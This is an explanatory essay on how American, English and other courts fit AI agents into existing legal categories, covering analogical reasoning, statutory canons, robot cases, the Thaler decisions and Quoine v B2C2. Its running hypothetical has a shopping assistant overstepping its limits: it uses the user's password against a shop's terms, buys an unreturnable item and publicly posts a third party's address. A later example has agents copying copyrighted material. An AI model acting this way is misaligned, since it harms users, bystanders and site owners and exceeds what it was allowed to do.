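# How courts fit AI agents into existing legal categories

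## How a court decides what a new thing is

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out tasks for someone with little step-by-step direction. It opens websites, fills in forms, writes to people and spends money, whereas a chatbot replies to questions. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) lists booking appointments, negotiating contracts and managing investment portfolios among the jobs that such software now does.

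When a dispute over an AI agent's work reaches court, the judge has to apply rules that legislators and earlier judges wrote for people, companies and things. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, as Ning and Ding point out, so American judges mostly start from existing legal categories. They decide whether the software fits one of those categories for the purpose of the rule in dispute. This classification applies only to that rule, so a judge who treats an AI agent as a mere instrument when deciding whether a contract exists has not yet decided how to treat it when somebody gets hurt.

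Western legal systems broadly divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is a human being, company or other body that can hold legal rights and duties, and so can sue and be sued. Ning and Ding think that AI agents fit neither category well. They propose three new classes, graded by how deeply a system is involved in computing, the physical world, social life and independent thinking, with limited legal personhood for the most deeply involved. Legislators in Idaho and Utah have instead declared that AI is not a legal person. Lawmakers would have to adopt any new classes, and judges cannot wait for that before deciding current cases.

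### A kettle for the user's brother

Suppose a woman tells a shopping assistant to buy an electric kettle for under $40 and send it to her brother. One company, the developer, built the AI system. Another, the deployer, offers it to the public as a shopping app. The woman, who gives the instructions, is the user. While nobody is watching, the assistant does three things that nobody told it to do. It signs in to an online shop with her password, although the shop's terms of use forbid automated buying. It orders a stovetop kettle that the shop will not take back. It also pastes the brother's home address into the public question box under the product.

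The shop wants to keep its money, and the user says she never agreed to buy that kettle. The shop also objects to the software having used its site at all, much as Amazon did when it sued Perplexity over a shopping assistant. Her brother, who has no contract with anyone, wants someone held responsible for the address. He cannot sue the assistant, because it is not a legal person. That leaves the user, the deployer and the developer, and which of them pays depends a good deal on the category the judge picks.

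Four categories matter most. A tool is a thing whose effects the law attributes to the person who uses it. A legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act for another, called the principal, and under that other's control. An employee works under an employer's direction, and the employer bears vicarious liability, which is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. A product is a thing put on the market whose maker can be liable for defects, often without proof of carelessness. In outline, and with variations from state to state, American law attaches these consequences to them:

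| Category | Who is liable | On what standard | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Whoever was using it | The ordinary standard for the claim, which for an accident is usually carelessness | That the defendant's own use caused the harm, with whatever fault the claim requires; for a contract, that the defendant used the tool to make it |
| Legal agent | The principal, for contracts and some wrongs; the legal agent also answers for its own wrongs | No personal fault needed, if the act fell within the principal's real or apparent authority | That the relationship existed and covered the act, or that the principal's own conduct led the claimant reasonably to think so (apparent authority) |
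| Employee | The employer, and the employee too | Vicarious: the employer's own care is no defence | An employment relationship, a wrong by the employee, and a link between that wrong and the job |
| Product | The manufacturer, and often the sellers | Often strict; for poor design or missing warnings, many courts ask what a reasonable maker would have done | That the thing is a product, that it had a defect when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused an injury of a kind the law covers |

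If the assistant is a tool, the brother must show that his sister used it carelessly, which will be hard if she used it the way everyone does. If it is like an employee, he doesn't have to show that she was careless, but he does have to show that the assistant itself did something wrongful, and it is far from clear what carelessness means for software. If it is a product, he can sue the companies, but product liability developed around physical injury and property damage and may not cover a leaked address. The category of legal agent fits a company better than a program, and in *Mobley v. Workday* it came up in relation to a vendor of hiring software, not the software itself.

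The shop would accept the label "tool" in the claim about the kettle, since the order would then count as the user's own. A judge could consistently agree with the shop about the order and with the brother about the address, because the two claims rest on different rules.

### From a mail coach to a motor car

Much of the law in England and the United States comes from earlier decisions, and judges there classify a new thing largely by comparing it with things that other judges have already classified. Pima Open's *Module 5*, a textbook chapter, quotes the philosopher Grant Lamond to distinguish this reasoning by analogy from following precedent. A judge follows precedent when the new case is the same as the old one, and reasons by analogy when it is only similar. Because similarity is open to dispute, a lawyer who wants the same result as in an earlier case has to name the features the two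 cases share, show why those features matter to the rule, and answer the differences the other side will raise.

In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses letters to describe the pattern. The decided case has features x, y and z, and the new case has x, y and a different feature, q. Some principle explains why the law treated the decided case as it did, and the new case should be treated the same way if it has the features that matter under that principle. Sunstein calls finding the principle the crucial step and the most difficult. In the kettle example, x might be that a customer set the purchase going, y that the shop shipped the goods in good faith, and q that software chose the goods. A judge can't tell from the pattern alone whether q matters.

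The standard example is a series of cases about defective goods, which the law professor Edward Levi traced in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). The series starts with *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English decision of 1842. The defendant had contracted to provide a mail coach, which broke down and injured a man. The man lost his case because he had no contract with the defendant, a relationship lawyers call privity. The privity rule kept many injured people from suing the makers of defective goods, but they could avoid it by showing that the article belonged to a class of especially dangerous things.

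New York's judges opened that class in 1852 with *Thomas v. Winchester*, where a seller had put a false label on a poison. The poison passed through a druggist to a customer, who won damages from the seller. Later claimants had to argue that their article was like the poison. Judges rejected that argument for a circular saw's balance wheel (1870) and a steam boiler (1873), but accepted it for a painter's scaffold (1882), a bottle of aerated water (1908) and a restaurant's coffee urn (1909). Larry Alexander's *Bad Beginnings* (1996) summarises the cycle Levi saw in these cases, in which judges build up a legal concept, it stays fixed for a time, and then it breaks down.

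The category broke down in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel made of defective wood crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, which had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. Buick's lawyers argued that the class of dangerous things included only poisons, explosives, weapons and other things made to injure or destroy. Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, replied that the court's own decisions had already gone beyond that definition by including a coffee urn, which nobody thinks of as an instrument of destruction.

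Cardozo then stated the principle that, in the majority's view, earlier cases had followed. If a thing is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made, it is a "thing of danger". If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker owes those people a duty of care, regardless of any contract. The car met both conditions. Buick had designed it to go fifty miles an hour. It had three seats, and the buyer was a dealer, who almost certainly would not use it himself.

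Cardozo devoted more of the opinion to the differences than to the similarities. He noted that the maker of the saw wheel had pointed out the flaw to a buyer who wanted something cheap, and that the wheel had then lasted five years. The boiler's buyer had tested it. The defendant in *Winterbottom* had supplied the coach but had not manufactured it. Cardozo also drew support from landlord law. A landlord who lets a run-down house is not normally liable to the tenant's guests, but one who lets a building for immediate use as a place of public entertainment can be, because injury to outsiders is then foreseeable.

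Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, and thought the majority had gone further than any earlier New York case. He also described the accident differently from Cardozo, noting that MacPherson was driving at eight miles an hour and that the wheel came from a reputable firm that had supplied Buick with eighty thousand wheels, none of them previously found to have defective wood. Each judge emphasized the facts that mattered under the rule he preferred.

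Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* gives the usual account of the decision as the start of modern product-liability law. The decision still based liability on carelessness, and liability without carelessness arrived in American product law mainly in the 1960s. The privity rule also fell gradually. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how New York's intermediate appeal courts both advanced and delayed the change.

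The case is awkward to apply to AI agents. A deployer that sells a shopping assistant under its own name resembles Buick, and the developer that supplied the model resembles the wheel maker. Cardozo expressly left open whether makers of component parts owe a duty to the final user. Buick lost partly because "ordinary and simple tests" would have found the bad wood. A court would need experts to decide whether any such test would have revealed the problem before the assistant posted an address. A leaked address also does not usually endanger life and limb, though it might for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

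### Does the comparison do any work?

Some legal theorists think judges who reason by analogy are fooling themselves or their readers. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, illustrate the objection with a green hat and a green truck, which are alike in colour and little else. Whether colour matters depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a shopper falls ill from contaminated tinned artichokes and sues the canner. A judge can't tell whether *MacPherson* applies just by comparing artichokes with cars. The two become alike once the judge knows that the car mattered because careless manufacture created a foreseeable danger. By then, the sceptics argue, the judge has a rule and can apply it directly, and the resemblance is a by-product of the rule.

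Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and scholar, made a harsher version of the complaint in a 2006 book review. He wrote that reasoning by analogy "belongs not to legal thought, but to legal rhetoric", and that it distracts the reader from the policy that decides the case. Patry (2006), in *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning*, goes through the example at issue. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that a hotel which relayed radio broadcasts to its guests' rooms needed a copyright licence, because the relay was like having an orchestra play in the hotel. In 1968 and 1974 the same court held that cable companies relaying television needed no licence, because they were like a viewer switching on a set. To reach those results, the justices had to limit the hotel case to its own facts. Congress undid all three results in 1976.

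That history makes it hard to believe that the orchestra analogy decided anything. Patry suggests that the court's real reason in the hotel case was to encourage efficient licensing, which the opinion could have stated and defended. Still, *Analogies* (2006), a law blog post, makes a fair reply to Posner, who also holds that law is the activity of deciding cases. The post argues that writing the justification is part of that activity, and that few people finish solving a problem before they start writing down the solution.

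Alexander goes further, arguing that only sound moral reasoning or a rule laid down by someone with authority can justify a decision. Alexander rejects reasoning by analogy as a third justification. Someone thinking through a moral question can revise an opinion about a particular example if it clashes with a good principle, but a judge reasoning by analogy must accept the earlier results, including the mistaken ones. Cardozo could explain the saw and boiler decisions but could not treat them as if they had never been made. The judge also knows the earlier cases only through their written opinions, which mention the facts that an earlier judge thought worth mentioning. Alexander still accepts that precedent can bind, because an earlier court can lay down a rule that later courts can be right to follow.

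One defence of reasoning by analogy, which Alexander attributes to Sunstein, is that people who would never agree on a theory of justice can still agree on which old case a new one resembles. If someone finds a brooch in a window frame, they may all think the case is closer to one about banknotes dropped in a shop, which the finder kept, than to one about two gold rings in a pool, which went to the landowner. They can then decide who keeps the brooch without agreeing on a theory. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" and considers it a virtue that they change the law in small steps.

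In *Exemplary Reasoning*, Scott Brewer (1996) concedes more to the sceptics. He describes a judge in doubt who starts from a hunch about which cases belong together, then guesses at a rule that would sort them, an "analogy-warranting rule". The judge tests the rule against the decided cases and against reasons that would justify it, adjusting on both sides until they fit, and only then applies it. Guessing the rule takes imagination, but Brewer insists that the rule must yield the result by strict logic and that a plausible rationale must explain why it sorts the cases as it does.

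Brewer shows that a judge can use the same reasoning to refuse a comparison. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case, a father promised to repay a stranger who had nursed his gravely ill son, then went back on it. Earlier judges had written that a moral obligation is enough to make a promise enforceable. Chief Judge Parker noticed that each of their cases involved an old debt, once legally binding, that bankruptcy or some other rule had since cancelled. He limited the rule to promises to pay such debts, and the stranger lost. Similarly, if every decision that holds a customer to an order placed by software concerned a program following fixed instructions, a lawyer for the kettle's buyer could argue that the rule covers only such programs.

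Schauer and Spellman are not fully satisfied with Brewer's account, since the first hunch may still rest on an unspoken preference about who should win. They think people perceive similarities directly, and that what people perceive depends on what they know. They find no evidence that legal training makes anyone better at analogy in general. Lawyers see deep similarities within law, as other experts do in their own fields. A judge who knows trespass and employment law well will therefore readily find comparisons there for an AI agent, but may have much less feel for which differences between two pieces of software are deep ones.

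The sceptics seem right that a judge cannot tell from resemblances alone which one matters, but past cases still limit the rules a judge can adopt. Cardozo's principle had to fit earlier decisions about a poison, a scaffold and an urn, a test he would not have faced if he had been free to announce any rule. *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (Sherwin, 1999) adds a modest argument that holds even if analogy has no special logical force. Reasoning by analogy pools the work of many judges, corrects the temptation to discount earlier decisions, and keeps change slow, though slow change is less valuable if the first few decisions were poor. Either way, the most useful sentence in an opinion about a new technology is the one in which the judge explains why the shared feature matters, as Cardozo did in *MacPherson*. The orchestra comparison was made without that explanation.

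### When the rule is a statute

Judges may restate a rule that earlier judges made, as Cardozo did, but they must take a statute's words as written and decide whether those words cover the new thing. To decide, they use standing rules called canons of interpretation, several of which were relevant in *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 Supreme Court case. McBoyle had moved a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal statute made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include automobiles, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails. The trial court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison.

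Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the court, reversed the conviction. One ground was ordinary meaning, the canon that undefined words carry their everyday sense. "Vehicle" can cover anything that carries people or goods, but in common speech it suggests something that moves on land. Another ground was that judges read general words at the end of a list in light of the other items, and everything else on this list ran along the ground. Holmes also noted that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, when Congress passed the statute, but that nobody had mentioned them in the debates.

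Holmes also appealed to fairness, writing that a criminal statute should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand. The same idea lies behind the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. The government's best argument was that stealing a plane and flying it to another state is just the kind of mischief that Congress had in mind. Holmes refused to extend the statute merely because "a similar policy applies", or on a guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of the matter. Congress later amended the statute to cover aircraft.

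Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach do not fit modern travel, and he expanded the class of dangerous things to match. Holmes, with a man's liberty at stake and a legislature able to amend its own text, refused to expand the class of vehicles at all. Judge-made law and statute are not entirely separate, however. Brewer, in Alexander's summary, counts *McBoyle* as reasoning by analogy too, because interpreting the last words of a list by the words before them means deciding what those earlier words have in common.

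Holmes was wary of interpreting a rule by its purpose. The best-known test of that approach comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and, perhaps with *McBoyle* in mind, aeroplanes. He thought that a word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where its meaning is unsettled, and that at the fringe the judge has to choose in light of the rule's purpose. Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied the same year with the example of a working army truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the ban was aimed at it. Fuller thought purpose governs the core as well.

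Another canon, especially important for AI agents, applies when a statute uses a legal term without defining it. American judges presume that the legislature intended the term's existing meaning in judge-made law. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a sculptor was an "employee" of the charity that had commissioned a statue. The Copyright Act did not define the word, so the justices used its common-law meaning. They considered the charity's right to control how the sculptor worked and factors such as who supplied the tools, and concluded that he was an independent contractor. By the same reasoning, marketing software as an "agent" does not make it one under a statute that uses the word.

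These canons can conflict in the kettle example. The shop might sue under a computer intrusion statute that forbids access "without authorization". In everyday language, the user's password looks like permission, but the statute's purpose of protecting computers from unwanted visitors may favour the shop. Such statutes often carry criminal penalties as well as allowing private suits. The Supreme Court held in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004) that a statute with both criminal and noncriminal applications must be read the same way in each, so the user or the deployer could invoke lenity even in a civil suit.

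### What a ruling settles

A court's decision binds lower courts in the same hierarchy, and it normally binds that court's own later judges unless they have power to overrule it. For all other judges it is persuasive, which means they may follow it if they find the reasoning good. Not long before *MacPherson*, a federal appeals court had held that a car maker owed no duty to a buyer further down the chain. Kentucky's highest court had decided the opposite. Cardozo discussed both decisions and several English cases, but none of them bound him, unlike New York's own scaffold case, which he treated as settled law.

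A ruling by an American federal trial judge does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a later case. Much of the early law on AI comes from trial courts, so its influence depends on how convincing it is and how few other rulings there are to cite. Legal scholars also disagree about which part of a binding decision later judges must follow. Lawyers distinguish the holding, which is what the court had to decide, from incidental remarks. By Alexander's account, Sunstein defines the holding narrowly, so that later judges must respect the result but may give new reasons for it. Alexander thinks the rule that the earlier court laid down constrains later judges. If he is right, the wording of an early opinion about AI agents matters as much as who won.

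The significance of a ruling also depends on the stage of the lawsuit. A defendant can start by filing a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw the case out. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. If the motion fails, the case continues, but nobody has proved anything yet. A headline reporting that a court "held" some software to be a product may therefore be based on a ruling that the claimant had described it well enough to continue. The parties often settle at this point, so no higher court reviews the ruling. A successful motion can end the claim, though that ruling may also depend on how the claimant framed it.

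The court decided *Winterbottom* itself on a demurrer, the ancestor of the motion to dismiss. According to Cardozo, the English judge Lord Esher later observed that the complaint had relied on the contract and had not fairly raised any separate duty. The ruling became the leading authority for a general rule about manufacturers, although it concerned one man's pleading and the defendant had manufactured nothing. *MacPherson*, by contrast, reached the appeal court after a jury had heard the evidence, and the trial judge had let the jurors decide whether Buick should have foreseen the danger.

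A preliminary injunction is an order that makes someone stop, or act, while a case is pending. In an American federal court, the claimant must show a likelihood of winning, a likelihood of harm that money could not later repair, a balance of hardship in the claimant's favour, and no conflict with the public interest. The judge works fast and on partial evidence. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that findings made at this stage do not bind the court at trial, so an order keeping the shopping assistant out of the shop would be based on a prediction about who will win. The losing side can usually appeal against such an order at once, whereas a defendant generally cannot do so when its motion to dismiss fails. An injunction may therefore be the quicker way to an opinion that binds other judges, although the appeal court can also decide the appeal on the balance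 of hardship, without classifying the software.

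## How courts sorted earlier machines, from toy robots to AI inventors

American judges were deciding cases about self-moving machines long before anyone built an AI agent. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), the law professor Ryan Calo gathered half a century of such cases, most of which legal scholars had never written about. He and a few research assistants went through hundreds of decisions, and the article presents nine case studies. Some concern actual robots, while in others the judge uses the word "robot" to describe a person.

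Calo found that judges nearly always picture a robot as a programmed machine with no will of its own, and concluded that this picture is poor and increasingly outdated. The judgments support the finding better than the conclusion.

### A toy, a fighter plane and a shipwreck

In 1958 Chief Judge Oliver, in *Marx v. United States*, had to decide how much duty an importer owed on a wind-up toy called "Mechanical Walking Robot". The rate was 35 per cent for figures of "animate objects" and 50 per cent for other toys with a spring mechanism. The dispute was over the word "animate", though later accounts sometimes say it was over whether robots are dolls. The importer's lawyer argued that a robot is a synthetic man, so a toy robot represents something animate. Oliver looked up "robot" and "animate" in dictionaries and found that "animate" meant alive. An earlier decision about toy vehicles had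 called the little drivers animate and the vehicles inanimate. Oliver classed the robot with the vehicles, as "a mere automaton", and the importer paid 50 per cent.

Another importer made the same argument about a battery-operated astronaut with a human face painted inside its head. Judge Maletz (1971), in *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States*, quoted Oliver and reached the same result, adding that no living being can turn its waist through 360 degrees or fire guns out of its chest. Neither judge explained why Congress had set a lower duty for figures of living things, so the rulings are hard to apply to anything except toys.

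In the next case, an army fighter flying on autopilot at 220 miles an hour hit a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, on a July morning in 1947, killing both people in the private plane. Their families sued the government. The army pilot testified to looking in every direction at fifteen-second intervals, but had not seen the other plane and did not know about the collision until after landing. In *Brouse v. United States*, District Judge Freed (1949) found that the crew had not kept a proper lookout and awarded a total of nearly $20,000. Freed wrote that those in charge of a plane "under robot control" cannot avoid the duty to keep watch. He treated a plane on autopilot like any other plane with a pilot, a comparison so obvious to him that he barely stated it.

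Freed's rule suits a machine with someone sitting next to it, but the woman who ordered the kettle was not watching her shopping assistant. People use such assistants largely so that they don't have to watch. To follow *Brouse*, a judge would first have to find that she, or the deployer, had a duty to watch. Freed could rely on federal flying rules as well as ordinary care, but shopping has no such rules.

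The third machine was a robotic submarine. The steamship *Central America* sank in a hurricane in 1857 and came to rest 8,000 feet down off South Carolina. The gold aboard was worth up to a billion dollars by 1992, when Judge Donald Russell recounted the story in the Fourth Circuit's *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company*. The group that found the wreck had to show possession to get a court order keeping rivals away, but none of its members had been down there. According to *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2017), the trial judge held in 1989 that filming and handling the wreck by remote control was the functional equivalent of visiting it, given the depth and the dangerous seas. The salvors had to have located the wreck, be able to see it live, have remotely operated equipment that could work on it under human direction, and intend to control the site. They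 met these conditions and got their order. The later appeal concerned who owned the gold.

Freed and the salvage judge both treated a machine as an extension of the people in charge of it. This reasoning cost the government money in Ohio and gave a company control of a wreck in the Atlantic. It doesn't inherently favor claimants or defendants, which may be one reason judges like it. Both machines, however, had a person at the controls, or at least within reach of them.

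### Singing puppets and human robots

Maryland once taxed food sold where the customer also got a "performance". In 1987 one of its appeal courts had to decide whether the life-sized mechanical puppets that danced and sang at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants were performing. The judges took a dictionary definition that mentioned skill and talent, and reasoned that a performance must leave room for spontaneous human mistakes. They held that the tax did not apply, because a pre-programmed robot has no skill and makes no such mistakes, and they likened the puppets to an embellished jukebox. The tax court had earlier added that the puppets did not exist when the legislature passed the tax, and that legislators would surely have exempted them along with radio and mechanical music. Holmes had refused to make that kind of guess about the stolen aeroplane in *McBoyle*.

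Better machines would weaken this decision more than any of the others, because its reasoning depends on what puppets could do in 1987. A court would have to reconsider how to classify a figure that made up its own songs and sometimes got them wrong.

In Calo's other group of cases, the "robots" are human. In *Frye v. Baskin*, a 1950 Missouri case, a boy let a girl who could not drive take the wheel of his father's Jeep. He told her to turn, then changed his mind, and she crashed trying to obey. The father sued her and lost. The appeal judges wrote that she had controlled the car "as if she had been a robot", so any carelessness was the boy's. Other judges criticize witnesses for testifying robotically, or insist that judges are not robots. Calo notes that a "robot" in these opinions is never at fault, because the fault belongs to whoever gives the orders.

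This is weak evidence that judges misunderstand machines. Calo concedes that most of the real robots in the cases were pre-programmed or remotely operated, so the judges described them about right. A judge who calls a frightened teenager a robot may still be able to learn how a particular piece of software works. Meg Jones, a technology-law scholar quoted in Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016), was more optimistic than Calo because she had seen some judges examine technical details closely.

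Calo's worry about the future is better founded. Calo uses the word "emergent" for machines that solve or cause problems in ways their programmers never imagined. Accident law normally makes people pay only for the kind of harm they could have foreseen. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.*, blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm into eating their young. Blasting is so dangerous that those who do it are liable even when they are careful, but the farmer lost because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. Calo imagines a car, programmed to experiment with saving energy, that starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and poisons its owner. It is unclear whether a court would call that foreseeable. The developer of an AI agent can foresee that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, but liability normally depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable.

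Judges could keep their old view of machines and look for a careless human every time. Calo cites a plane crash in which the autopilot seemed the more obvious cause, but the court avoided deciding whether it was at fault by holding the airline liable for loading the plane badly. Calo thinks that doing this routinely would sometimes put the blame on people who could not have foreseen the harm.

### The Android Fallacy and its opposite

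In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), law professor Neil Richards and roboticist William Smart worry that judges may think robots are "just like people" and that a humanoid robot differs in some meaningful way from any other. They call this idea the "Android Fallacy" and argue that courts should treat robots as programmable tools.

Calo's examples show that a machine's appearance is a poor guide to how independently it acts. The Chuck E. Cheese puppets had faces but could not depart from their script. Amazon's warehouse robots look nothing like people, yet they rearrange the stock, so there may be no human who knows where a given item is. An AI agent has no face either, but it writes "I" and apologises for its mistakes, which can easily lead a reader to think that it promised something or ought to have known better.

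People do respond differently to humanlike machines, however, and Calo cites the researcher Kate Darling's argument that law may one day have to take this into account. The rule of apparent authority already lets courts do so, since a judge can ask how a customer reasonably understood a chatbot's message without assuming that the chatbot meant anything.

Ning and Ding object that calling everything a tool hides features that matter, such as software's ability to negotiate a contract by itself. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent sets up further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can reply that the request was lawful and general, and the developer can reply that the product has many legitimate uses. If the software is a tool, it is hard to say who used it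 to do the copying.

Making the software a legal person would not help the copyright owner much, since the software has no money. Ning and Ding cite Bryson, Diamantis and Grant for the further danger of "responsibility laundering", in which people hide behind an artificial person that takes the blame. So both mistakes can let the same people escape responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang propose to keep AI systems as property and use their design as evidence of how careful their makers and users were. A judge would examine how a system pursues goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has. That seems compatible with ordinary negligence law, although the expert evidence it requires would be too expensive for a small lawsuit, such as one over a kettle.

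### Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, insisted that his machines had worked alone, which allowed courts to rule on whether a machine could have the status of a person. In 2019 he applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. The US patent office refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

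Judge Leonard Stark wrote that the Patent Act's definition of an inventor settled the question, so the court did not need to ponder metaphysics. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, but does not define "individual". The Supreme Court had already interpreted that word in a statute about torture, and held that it ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found that the Patent Act's wording supported the ordinary meaning. The Act uses "himself or herself", but not "itself", where it requires inventors to state that they believe they are the original inventor. Thaler relied on another section, under which the way an invention was made does not count against its patentability. Stark answered that this section concerns whether an advance is too obvious to patent, not who can be an inventor.

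The judges did not decide whether an AI system can believe anything. They also did not address inventions that people make with AI's help. The patent office partly addressed those inventions in 2025 with guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) was harder to decide from the text, because Congress never defined "author" in the Copyright Act. Thaler had tried to register a picture with another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded from the rest of the Act that an author must be human. Copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse and children. Where the Act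 mentions machines, it treats them as things that authors use. The Copyright Office had also required a human author before Congress passed the Act in 1976.

Thaler's best reply was that companies count as authors of what their employees create, and companies are not human. Millett pointed out that Congress wrote that the employer "is considered" the author, which implies that the employer is not really the author. The court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute to a picture made with AI. It also did not consider Thaler's fallback argument that he was the author himself, because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

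The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2023 that DABUS could not be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention and requires an applicant to name the "person or persons" believed to be the inventor. Lord Kitchin held that this meant a natural person. Thaler also claimed the inventions because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. Kitchin replied that the farmer's rule applies only to physical things, and an invention is not a physical thing. He added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

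In 2021 an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, read the text differently and ruled for Thaler. He noted that "inventor" is formed like "dishwasher" and "lawnmower", words that can describe things. Five judges reversed his decision the next year.

These cases concern who can receive a right, whereas the shop and the brother want to know who must pay. Millett's point about property also applies here, since a machine that cannot own anything cannot pay damages. Otherwise the rulings don't settle the choice between tool, product and the other categories. Kitchin's remark suggests that Thaler might have done better if he had claimed less for his machine.

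### Idaho and Utah

Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Mukherjee and Chang cite an Idaho statute of 2022 and a Utah statute of 2024. Idaho's denied personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's barred government bodies, including courts, from recognising personhood in a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. These groupings suggest that the drafters were thinking about lawsuits on behalf of lakes at least as much as about software.

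Neither statute settles who is liable for what the shopping assistant does. An Idaho judge can still call it a tool or a product. Treating it like an employee would be harder to justify, because the judge would have to explain how there can be a wrong for the employer to be liable for when no person committed one.

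## Quoine v B2C2: contracts made by software with no human watching

Late one evening in April 2017, two computer programs in Singapore made contracts worth thousands of bitcoin, and no human knew until afterwards. In the lawsuit that followed, everyone accepted that software can make a contract, but the parties disagreed about whether such a contract stands when the price is absurd. To decide that, the judges had to determine what a company knows while a program is acting for it.

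### A password change and a price of ten bitcoin

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an online cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's own orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords for security and forgot to update that program. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. The alert that should have reported the failure was off.

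Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange, and by the evening of 19 April few orders were left. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. With so few orders to go by, the exchange's software calculated that their accounts no longer covered their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. Pulsar's first purchases cost about 0.039 bitcoin per ether, close to the usual 0.04. As the cheap offers ran out, the price climbed to 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 p.m. the cheapest offers left came from B2C2, an English trading firm, which was asking 10 bitcoin or slightly less.

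Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written that number into the firm's trading software in June 2016. The software normally worked out its prices from other traders' orders and would have stopped working without them, so Boonen gave it a fallback price, which he called a "deep price". He first set it close to infinity, then at the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin, and finally at 10, partly so that exchanges would not reject the order. He wanted a price so favourable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

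B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. The ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the usual rate, so the buyers paid roughly 250 times the market price. (The trial judge counted seven trades and the majority on appeal counted thirteen, but their totals agree.) Pulsar, one of the buyers, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. The exchange's software took more than 3,000 anyway, because nobody had programmed it to check the balance.

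At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that posting a notice without telling customers did not change the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was mistake. Because Pulsar and Tomita were the buyers, the mistake had to be theirs, and the appeal judges assumed without deciding that Quoine could rely on it.

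### Whose knowledge counts

Courts rarely release a party from a contract because of its own mistake, since the other side has to be able to rely on the deal. Singapore law makes two exceptions. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a judge can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a website offered printers at the wrong price. The buyers knew the offer was too good to be true and hurried to order, and they could not hold the seller to it.

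Nobody at B2C2 could have known of the mistake at 11.52 p.m. If courts counted only what people knew at that moment, a trader could keep any bargain its software made, however obvious the other side's error.

Simon Thorley, who tried *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) in the Singapore International Commercial Court, avoided that result by comparing the trading software to a kitchen blender, since both do only what someone has set them up to do. With a blender, what matters is the knowledge of the cook who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. But a trading program may run for years after someone switches it on, so Thorley looked to the programmer who had made it work as it did, and to what he knew when he wrote the relevant part.

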